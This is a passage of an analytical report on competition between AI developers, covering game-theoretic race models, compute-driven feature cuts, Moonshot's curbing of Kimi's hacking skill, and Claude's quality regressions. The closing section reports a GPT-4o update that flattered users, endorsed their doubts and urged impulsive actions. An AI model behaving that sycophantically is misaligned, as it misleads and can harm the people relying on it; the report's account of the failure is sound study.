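With enmity at 0.5 and a lead of 0.05, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90 per cent. If it chose 0.2, the runner-up could win with a level just under 0.15. That win would be worth almost 0.15 to the runner-up, compared with 0.10 from the leader's success. With a lead of 0.4, the leader can choose a level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20 per cent. The danger depends on how close the second team is, however good the first is. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) reach a related result for states in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where a laggard that is weak, or only moderately hostile,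 does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

The teams behave differently when none of them knows any team's capability, even its own. Each of the n teams then has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than a rival's win. But it also adds ε of risk in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en). Adding teams makes each one more careless, because a team that is less likely to build the AI expects to lose less by making it dangerous.

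With enmity at 1 and μ at 1.5, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Information usually makes the race more dangerous, because a team takes risks when it knows it is weak, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close. Teams that know nothing about capabilities take a moderate level of care. But when enmity and μ are both low, it can be safer for teams to know every team's capability than only their own. With two teams, enmity at 0.5 and μ at 0.4, the chance of disaster is 73 per cent if they know every capability and 82 per cent if each knows only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, enmity is 1 and μ is 10, the risk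 falls from 1.3 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

The result about information is probably the least reliable part of Armstrong's model. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) describes later work in which revealing capabilities reduces the risk, except in a highly competitive race where cutting corners almost guarantees a win. Armstrong's model is close to that exception because it assumes the highest score always wins, however small the lead, whereas real AI companies that are slightly behind still sell their products.

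### How companies spend cheaper safety on speed

Making safety cheaper, an obvious remedy, may not reduce risk in these races, where teams give up safety to gain speed. Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe modeled this effect, and Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains it with a hypothetical case. Researchers find a cheap way to make AI systems safer and tell every company about it, but some years later the systems that companies release are as risky as before.

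The explanation is risk compensation, as when people drive faster because they are wearing seat belts. Suppose a new technique cuts a model's risk from 10 to 5 per cent. The developer can release that model and keep the full reduction in risk, or it can train a more capable model, let the risk climb back towards 10 per cent, and take customers from its rivals. If the rivals have the technique too, a developer that releases the safer model may fall behind.

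In the model, any improvement in safety reduces the risk if companies are already so reckless that they are building the most capable systems they can, because they cannot use the improvement to go faster. Modeling Cooperation concludes that small safety improvements may help most when companies care least about safety. When companies are fairly careful, only a large improvement is certain to help.

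Gan (2026) quantifies this effect in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In his model, three companies divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers, during the period when AI goes from automating programming to surpassing the best human scientists. His assumption of a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed comes from another group's scenario, so his results are useful for comparing cases but not for estimating the actual danger.

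In Gan's analysis, if safety research becomes 25 per cent more productive and companies don't change speed, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 63 per cent. But the companies respond by raising the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50 to 61 per cent, so the chance falls only to 66 per cent. Across the improvements Gan tries, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain, much less than the puzzle suggests.

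More computing power doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Jensen and colleagues let each developer divide its compute between performance and safety. In one version of their model, performance p grows with the square root of the compute spent on it, and safety s, the odds of avoiding a disaster, is proportional to

√(compute spent on safety) / p^θ

The exponent θ measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. Suppose a developer doubles its compute and divides it in the same proportions as before. If θ is 0.5, its odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 19 per cent. If θ is 1.5, they fall by 16 per cent, because the developer's ability to build powerful systems has outgrown its ability to make them safe. The effect reverses at θ = 1, so above that value cheaper chips make the race more dangerous. Nobody has measured θ for current models.

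### The Chicago study

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first, and safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the firm down. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

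When more than a certain number of firms compete, they keep racing to achieve AGI even though it has become a bad bet. Dziuda told UChicago News (*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*) that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

For example, suppose that reaching AGI first is worth $100 billion if there is no catastrophe, that a catastrophe costs each of three companies $200 billion, and that its chance is 40 per cent if all three race. The winner then expects to lose $20 billion. A company that races has a one in three chance of winning, so it expects to lose $60 billion. If it withdraws and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 35 per cent, it expects to lose $70 billion. It therefore races, even though all three companies would be better off if none did.

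Extra resources always bring AGI closer, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that their effect on the risk also depends on the number of firms, reversing at the same threshold. With few firms, giving each one more resources can reduce the risk, because the firms spend some of them on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated industry. A firm can also gain by credibly committing to a slower, safer approach, since its rivals should then slow down too.

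Gan is less hopeful about a single company's restraint. In his model, rivals respond to it only partly, and for small changes they may not respond at all. Companies race because each counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates, and because arriving early makes it more likely to win the market. Gan calculates how much danger a month's delay would have to remove before a company accepted it. Three companies acting together would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25 percentage points in the cumulative hazard, a measure of total danger. A company racing alone against two others would require 8.3 points, of which 7.5 come from the contest for the market. But the 7.5 is mostly a consequence of an assumption, because Gan set the strength of that contest to make the model reproduce the racing speed he had assumed.

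Armstrong, the Chicago group and Gan all conclude that more competitors usually mean more danger. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, because all three assume in their models that there is a prize for being ahead and that one careless developer can cause a disaster for everyone.

### When safety helps a company to win

In all these models, safety work slows a developer down or uses resources that it could have spent on speed, but this isn't true of every product. Jensen and colleagues cite self-driving cars, which people are unlikely to buy unless they are both capable and safe. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) examines business customers who build products on a developer's AI model and bear costs when it is unsafe. These customers will pay more for a safer model, which gives the developer a reason to invest in safety, and competition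 among them generally increases that investment.

A small change to Armstrong's model shows how much this matters. Suppose buyers or recruits reward precautions, so that each unit of safety still costs a team one point but also wins back v points. The score becomes c − (1 − v)s, and the leader's safety level becomes Δ/(e(1 − v)). With the small lead of 0.05 and enmity of 0.5, the results are:

| Reward for safety, v | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
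|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0% |

If v is greater than 1, the careful team scores higher and every team chooses complete safety, however many teams there are and however much they dislike one another. The race to the bottom then becomes a race to the top, in which developers copy one another's precautions to win staff, customers or trust. The table also suggests that a modest reward achieves little, and that most of the improvement comes when the reward nearly makes up for what a team loses by being careful.

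Customers mainly reward safety that protects them. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its clients' data, but it has much less reason to pay for tests that protect strangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many of AI's potential harms fall on third parties. So v may well be high for reliability and some kinds of security, and close to zero for the tests that matter most for preventing a catastrophe.

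### Smaller prizes, visible rivals and private harm

Changing the other assumptions can slow the race without making anyone compete on safety. One assumption is that only the winner matters. In Armstrong's model the losing teams build nothing, but real companies can make money in second or third place. When Gan makes the contest half as sensitive to arrival dates, the companies cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50 to 8 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 12 per cent when arrival dates don't affect who wins.

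Gan finds that companies would slow down as much as they would under a common rule if they all published every capability finding immediately. No company could then get ahead, and each would bear all the danger that its own research added. The result depends on complete and immediate publication, and a delay of a few months would restore much of the advantage of racing. Gan also leaves out foreign competitors who could read the findings.

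Another assumption is that companies choose their precautions without seeing what their rivals do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can watch each other's progress and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a constant fraction g of the companies' top speed, and a disaster is possible only while the more advanced company is ahead of safety research. The companies can race, or they can slow capability development so that safety research can keep up, which is called pacing.

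Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If both companies race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). A company that slows down alone loses (1 − g)α of growth. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the outcome depends on how the rate of disaster compares with these two amounts. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race. If it is between the two amounts, both racing and pacing are stable. If it is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is no longer stable, because even a company whose rival never slows down gains by pausing briefly.

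With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1. At a rate of 0.9, both companies would prefer pacing. Yet in one example, a company slightly ahead of a rival that always races earns 0.3448 by racing too and only 0.3396 by slowing down first. The middle range has a width of (1 − g)β, so it grows with the damage that a rival's progress does, and fiercer competition makes the outcome depend more on what each company expects of the other.

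Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If a company can hide its internal models for long enough, it can build a lead before its rival notices, and in the middle range pacing usually fails once that delay passes a certain length. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, describes a starker case in which weak enough monitoring allows both firms to race until disaster is certain. This is the opposite of Armstrong's warning about information, because his teams choose once and can use what they know only to cut corners, while Fudenberg and Koh's companies can reward restraint and punish its absence. AI companies release models repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's analysis is the better guide here. But it lets rivals observe capability, which benchmarks partly reveal after a release, and it is much harder to observe whether a rival tested its model for two days or two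 weeks.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the risk of a disaster that hurts everyone does not deter developers from deploying, however large the loss. The loss appears in every player's payoff, so it cancels out when a player decides whether to deploy now or wait. Fudenberg and Koh find that a high enough risk does stop the race, because in their model the leading company can reduce the danger by pausing. If a rival is only a few weeks behind, the leader's pause reduces the danger for only those few weeks, and the cancellation argument is closer to the truth. Several developers now release comparable models within weeks of one another, so fear of catastrophe probably does little to slow any single company.

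Developers in a race may choose unsafe development even when they bear the risk themselves. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. The safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, while the unsafe one moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The unsafe choice also raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Players chose the unsafe option no less often when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60.

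That comparison was one of two predictions the researchers had registered in advance, and the data supported neither. In further analysis, they found that the 338 participants were more likely to make an unsafe choice after their opponent had made one. Players who were behind also took more risks, but this result was weaker and was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Volunteers in a short game are a poor substitute for a company's managers, but the experiment gives some support to the idea that people respond more to a rival's behaviour than to the size of the risk.

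### Amodei's race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that rivalry can also raise standards. Many recruits, he writes, joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and rivals can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them.

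In the altered version of Armstrong's model, a practice that attracts better researchers increases v. This is plausible because good researchers are scarce and know more than most customers about what careful testing involves, so they might favor a company for safety work that a bank would never ask about. But recruits can see whether a company has a safety team or a published policy far more easily than whether the team had enough time before the last launch, so rivals may copy the team and the policy and still cut the tests.

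The evidence is thin. Amodei is describing his own company's influence, and he names no rival or practice in his account of the recruits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* confirms that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but finds limited evidence on whether these work in the long term.

The main objection is that a company must build frontier models to have this influence, and building them speeds up the race. Amodei accepts much of this. He says the race to the top works better for the leading company, though it works to some extent for others, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He denies that the race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

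Gan's figures give a rough idea of how large the benefit would need to be. The chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two racing companies and 75 per cent with three. A third company that joined to set a good example would have to reduce the danger by 22 percentage points just to offset the risk added by its own entry. This comparison is unfair to Anthropic if another developer would have taken its place, since the number of competitors would then have been the same, but nobody can check whether that would have happened.

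A careful company has one good reason to want to be ahead: in Armstrong's model, only a developer with a comfortable lead has room to be safe. But it must then use that lead to work on safety while its rivals try to close the gap. Jensen and colleagues found that subsidizing a developer's compute usually makes the race safer if that developer takes safety much more seriously than its rivals, but often makes the race more dangerous if it takes safety only somewhat more seriously.

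So the argument depends on how different the careful company is from its rivals. Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission. If so, it has done what the argument requires, though outsiders would need to compare particular launches to judge how often. In the same essay he proposes legislation to limit the pace of development, which suggests he doesn't expect a good example to be enough. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that such proposals may not be purely public-spirited, since common rules also ease the pressure on a company to keep up with its rivals.

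### The missing choices

These models can't show what a company cuts first, because most of them leave out features and reliability. Armstrong's teams choose only a safety level, and the Chicago group's firms choose only between speed and safety, so safety is the only thing they can cut to go faster. Gan instead fixes safety research at 5 per cent of computing power, so a company that speeds up takes the compute from its customers. When he raises the safety share to 25 per cent for everyone, the companies put the other 75 per cent into capability research and leave nothing for customers. No real company could do this for long, because customers help to pay for the chips.

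A company that is a week behind its rivals can launch without its video feature, launch with one that often fails, or give the testers four days instead of ten. Testing is probably most at risk, as in the multitask model, because outsiders can't easily see it. A close race adds to the pressure because buyers are comparing products side by side.

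## Cutting or delaying features

Developers cut features more openly than they cut tests, because customers notice when a product disappears or never arrives. In most known cases from 2025 and 2026, companies cut or delayed features because they were short of chips or the product didn't work well enough, while safety was the reason much less often.

### Closing Sora to save computing power

OpenAI's Sora app turned written descriptions into short, shareable videos. It came out in September 2025 and soon topped the iPhone App Store, according to CNN's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch*. On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close the app and the API that let other companies' software use the model. It also decided not to support video generation in ChatGPT, as Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reports.

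OpenAI said it had to make trade-offs on products with high compute costs. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI cuts Sora with $1M-a-day costs to free up resources* (2026) puts the cost of running Sora at about $1 million a day. If a chip costs $2.50 an hour and chips made up the whole bill, that would pay for almost 17,000 chips running day and night. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) describes a shortage of processing power at all the leading developers.

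The shortage forced OpenAI to cut something, and it probably chose Sora because the app lost money. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company wanted to move the resources to more profitable investments, and Axios notes that it was preparing for a possible sale of shares to the public. If video had earned more per chip than business customers did, OpenAI might have kept Sora and limited something else.

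Sora had also raised alarms in Hollywood and elsewhere (AP, 2026), and closing it removed a source of deepfakes, realistic fake videos of real people. But OpenAI gave compute and focus as its reasons. This is fairly believable, since citing safety would have made the company look better.

OpenAI kept the Sora research team. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) reports, citing a spokesperson, that the team would work on simulating the physical world for robots. OpenAI closed the product in stages, giving app users about a month, until 26 April, and keeping the API open until 24 September. Developers had presumably built products on the API and needed time to replace it, so closing the API freed no chips for six months.

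### The "code red" of December 2025

OpenAI had already given ChatGPT priority over other projects. On 1 December 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff and called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Google had released Gemini 3 the month before, and many users thought it was better than ChatGPT.

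OpenAI's "code red" memo delayed work on advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse. The motive was competition, and safety played no visible part in the decision. Gizmodo's *OpenAI's code red crisis memo teases new model and ads in ChatGPT* also mentions temporary transfers between teams, so the company seems to have been short of staff time at least as much as chips. OpenAI still planned to release a new reasoning model the following week.

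SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025) reports that Altman wanted ChatGPT to become faster, more reliable and easier to personalise. Personalisation is a feature, so he was partly exchanging some features for others, but he was also cutting scope to improve reliability, roughly as Beck told software teams to do in 1999. The evidence comes from a leaked memo and unnamed employees, but it is better than usual because the memo recorded the choice when Altman made it.

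### Serving fewer people

A developer can also release a finished model to only some of its customers. In February 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had run out of GPUs, the chips that run AI models. The company therefore released GPT-4.5 first to subscribers who paid $200 a month, and began opening it to the $20 plan about a week later. In August he told reporters that OpenAI had better models than it was offering, but lacked the capacity to serve them.

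Outsiders couldn't check the August claim, and it suited a company raising money to build data centres, but the arithmetic is plausible. If a new model needed ten times as many chips per request as the old one, giving it to everyone would multiply the company's chip needs by ten, while giving it to 5 per cent of users would raise them by only 45 per cent.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, apparently went further and paused subscriptions in July 2026 because demand for its GPUs was too high. Forkast mentions this only in passing.

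Developers may limit a launch for reasons other than scarce chips. On 30 September 2026 Google gave its new flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, to selected cybersecurity partners, with no date for a public release. Google was also taking part in a US government programme for access to models before release, according to Reuters' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026), so security was probably the main reason. By 13 October Google had released Argon to developers and businesses worldwide, according to Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

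### Siri and Muse Spark

In June 2024 Apple announced a version of its voice assistant, Siri, that would understand complicated requests and find answers in a user's own data. In March 2025, when the features were almost due, Apple said they would take longer than it had thought. It expected to deliver them "in the coming year", according to Axios' *Apple confirms delay for AI-enhanced Siri* (2025).

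*Apple's Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes* (Willison, 2025) quotes a Bloomberg report of an internal meeting. A manager named Walker told staff that Apple had delayed the AI features because of their quality, and that they worked properly only two-thirds to 80 per cent of the time. At those rates, three requests in a row would all succeed only about 30 to 50 per cent of the time. Walker added that Apple's competitors might have launched the features in that state.

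Apple kept selling phones on schedule without the new Siri, cutting scope to protect both the date and reliability. It could do this because people buy iPhones for many other reasons, but the delay was still embarrassing. Axios' *Delays cast a cloud over Apple Intelligence* (2025) reports that Apple took down a 2024 advertisement for the features. Customers also sued over its advertising. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next AI models would be based on Google's Gemini models, including those for a more personal Siri due that year.

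In 2026 Meta delayed developers' API access to Muse Spark, its first closed model. It released the model in April and planned to open the API at the same time. Two days after the release, its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote publicly that the API was coming soon. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, as cited by 鲍 in *再度推迟发布，Meta继续在“AI泥潭”挣扎*, Meta first postponed the API to May, because tests had exposed bugs and it needed to build more infrastructure, and then to June.

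In early June Meta was testing the API with selected partners and expected to release it that month, according to Dunya News' *Meta repeatedly pushes back new AI model release for developers* (2026). Meta seems to have missed that date too, since the API apparently arrived with the model's next version, which Meta announced on 9 July in *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*. The known reasons for the delays are technical and unrelated to safety.

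### Flagship models that weren't good enough

Google never released Gemini 3.5 Pro, the large model that Pichai had promised for June 2026. A spokesperson confirmed the cancellation when the company announced Argon. In July, citing 10 current and former employees, Bloomberg had reported that the model was late because Google was trying to improve it, particularly at coding. Bloomberg also reported that Google updated the training data in late June but the results were still disappointing (summarised in Reuters' *Google Gemini launch delayed as tech falls short of internal goals*, 2026).

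Google could have released 3.5 Pro on time for everything except coding, but it held back the whole model and kept releasing the smaller Flash models. Its spokesperson told Reuters that the company was testing 3.5 Pro with partners and talking to the US government, so a security review may have contributed to the delay. But the employees blamed performance, and Google would have had little reason to retrain the model on new coding data if it were only waiting for officials.

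A delay like this doesn't necessarily help safety testers, who may have to repeat their tests on the final version.

Meta had a similar failure in 2025 with a model called Behemoth. Its engineers couldn't improve the model enough, and the company first delayed it and then never released it.

Schedule changes at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, are harder to interpret because they came with little explanation. In April 2025 Musk said that Grok 3.5 would reach some subscribers the following week. xAI never released a model under that name, and it released Grok 4 in July. Musk had suggested in June that he might change the version number, so Grok 4 may have been the same model, released late. In November he moved Grok 5 from the end of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026.

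### Hacking skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro

For safety, Moonshot curbed the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it released in October 2026. Anyone can download, run or modify an open-weight model's files, and the company can't recall them or update their safeguards once people have copies. Moonshot therefore said it didn't want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports.

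Moonshot's model had become good at hacking, though no one had trained it to hack. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the model's general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing.

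Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the company's results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but they reversed only a sixth of the 57.2 points that the new training had added to the hacking score. This is probably because finding a flaw in a program and fixing it require much the same knowledge, so a developer that keeps the coding data also keeps most of the hacking ability.

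Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the released model on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to break into. On three new ranges, it did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic had released in June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first open-weight model to reach this level. This is consistent with Moonshot's aim, since Mythos 5 was no longer Anthropic's most capable model. But that aim was modest, because it allows an open model to become more dangerous every few months as long as closed models reach the same level first.

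The case also differs from the others because filtering the training data probably freed very few chips, whereas closing Sora freed thousands. Moonshot had to train and test another version to measure the filter's effect. Nothing suggests that the company was trying to meet a deadline or save compute.

### Separate products, unannounced work and rankings

Sora was fairly easy to drop because ChatGPT worked just as well without it. Moonshot found that a skill is much harder to separate from the rest of a general model.

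Unannounced work is the easiest to delay because people outside the company don't know about it and can't complain. OpenAI hadn't publicly acknowledged working on advertising when Altman postponed it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI to improve ChatGPT and delay initiatives like advertising, report says* (2025). Outsiders learned of the delay only through a leak.

Companies protect the abilities that buyers use to rank models, above all coding. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises a score of 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If the model had lost 9.5 points on that test, as it did on the private hacking test, it would have scored below Astra. Google missed its release date by months rather than release a flagship that was weak at coding.

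Delaying a publicly promised feature can be expensive, but companies still do it. Apple, Google and Meta all missed dates that they or their executives had given. The share price of Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell nearly 3 per cent after Bloomberg's report.

### Short of chips or short of time

A shortage of chips and a shortage of time probably lead to different cuts. Suppose a developer two weeks from a launch runs a video app on 2,000 chips and needs another 500 chips for the whole two weeks for its final safety tests. Closing the app frees 672,000 chip-hours before the launch and the same amount every two weeks after that. Cancelling the tests frees 168,000 chip-hours once, so a developer that needs chips should close the app instead.

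If a developer needs time, closing the app helps little. It brings the launch forward only if the app's staff or chips can speed up the remaining work, and in the last two weeks they often can't. Cancelling the tests brings the launch forward by two weeks. Dropping features saves time mainly when it is done earlier in the schedule.

There is fairly good evidence that AI developers cut products when computing power is short. OpenAI closed Sora and restricted GPT-4.5 when it was short of chips, and it said so at the time. But a company that announces such cuts may also take chips from its safety researchers without saying so, so these cases can't show that developers protect safety work during a shortage.

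The second half of the claim has less support here. When a flagship model was too weak, Google and Meta delayed the release, and Apple postponed its features. OpenAI postponed side projects during its "code red" after a rival's launch, so pressure to move quickly can also reduce scope. Safety tests are most at risk when a finished, competitive model is waiting only for them, and none of these companies was in that situation. The best evidence on it comes from outside testers, such as those who spoke to Axios.

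## Shipping products that work less well

A developer that keeps its launch date and all its features can still save time by leaving faults in the product. After the launch, it can save compute by using less of it on each answer. Both are harder to spot than a missing feature. A chatbot gives different answers to the same question even when it hasn't been changed, so users may need weeks to be sure that it has got worse.

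### Making each answer cheaper

Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and every token they write takes chip time. If an average request uses 3,000 tokens of reasoning and 1,000 of answer, halving the reasoning cuts the total by 37.5 per cent, from 4,000 tokens to 2,500. Users get their answers sooner and may see no difference on easy questions, but the model will make more mistakes on hard ones because it has less room to try an approach and check it.

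A developer can also switch to a smaller model, or compress the one it has by storing its internal numbers less precisely. A model with 70 billion of these numbers takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each and 70 gigabytes at one byte each, so the compressed version fits on fewer chips. The rounding rarely matters, but it can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely. Users may then see odd mistakes that they can't reproduce.

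With routing, software estimates how hard each request is and sends the easy ones to a cheaper model. If 60 per cent of requests go to a model that costs a fifth as much, the total cost falls by 48 per cent. But a short, simple-looking question about a contract may be very hard to answer well. When the software misjudges requests like this, users can get an excellent answer to one question and a poor answer to the next.

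Unlike the other methods, usage caps give users fewer answers without making each answer worse, so a cap is closer to a cut in scope than in reliability. Users notice a cap immediately because it locks them out in the middle of their work, and they can tell that the company is short of chips. A company that would rather not reveal the shortage has a reason to prefer the other methods.

### Claude's bad months in 2025 and 2026

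In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* blames three bugs and says the company never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

The first bug sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers Anthropic had set up for much longer documents. At first it affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests, but after a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load, this rose to 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some had many, because the system tended to keep sending a user to the same server.

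The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The third made the system overlook the most probable next token. Both involved software meant to make the models run faster. In the third case, Anthropic's quick approximate method for finding the most probable tokens returned completely wrong results under some conditions. Anthropic replaced it with an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency. The company's denial may well be true, but its efforts to save computing power still made the product less reliable.

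Bugs affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours and some Sonnet 4 requests for almost a month (Willison, 2025). Anthropic's tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and the company's privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

The 2026 episode is more revealing because it included deliberate trade-offs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that users described very different symptoms depending on when they used the product and which features they relied on. Three separate changes caused these problems, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes them in detail.

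On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because at the high setting the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results but much shorter waits for most tasks. The change also let users do more before reaching their usage limits. Anthropic told users about it and let them switch back, but most kept the default. On 7 April, after more complaints, Anthropic reversed the change, which it now called the wrong trade-off.

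The second change was also meant to save money and time, but the problems users noticed came from a bug in it. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, to make restarting cheaper. Instead it kept deleting reasoning at every later step. The model kept working but increasingly lost track of why it had made its earlier choices, and it became forgetful and repetitive. The bug probably also made sessions more expensive, because the system could no longer reuse text it had already processed. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests had missed the bug. Anthropic later found that its newer model, Opus 4.7, could spot it when given all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 could not.

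The third change came with the launch of Opus 4.7 on 16 April. Anthropic knew that the model was wordy and, among other remedies, instructed it to keep final answers under 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no harm. After complaints, the company ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It removed the instruction on 20 April. It is fairly typical for a company launching a product with a known fault to find a quick remedy, check it with the tests it has, and fix the rest later.

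"We never intentionally degrade our models," Anthropic writes in the same account. The effort change is consistent with that statement only if "models" excludes the product's settings. The underlying model stayed the same, but the product used less of its ability, and users judge the product. Anthropic says it made the change because of long waits and does not mention a shortage of chips. Less reasoning reduces both waiting time and chip use, so outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

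Anthropic has promised broader tests, gradual releases and a waiting period for any change that might make Claude less intelligent. These should help, but all three take time, which is scarce for a company that releases a major model every few weeks.

### High scores and inconsistent answers

Anthropic's tests missed these faults partly because an average score can hide occasional failures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test from Google published in November, is an attempt to measure such failures directly. Its 544 questions are all easy for people and come in groups of four similar ones. In one question, the model counts the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them.

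The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try, and in four tries they could solve something in every group. But when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, they averaged 85.8 per cent, and the best reached 92.4 per cent. Among 12 models that Kelly and colleagues compared in more detail, the least consistent scored 18.6 per cent on this measure, although it could solve almost everything in four tries.

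These figures overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong. The gap between the two kinds of score still matters to anyone who wants to leave a model working alone. If a model gets each step right 97 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only 54 per cent of the time.

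Buyers mostly compare models on single-try scores, so a developer in a hurry can neglect consistency without falling in the rankings. The damage may also be expensive to repair. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. A company can restore a reasoning setting in an afternoon, but improving a model's visual perception probably requires more training.

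### The update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how this happened.

The update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra reward during training. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

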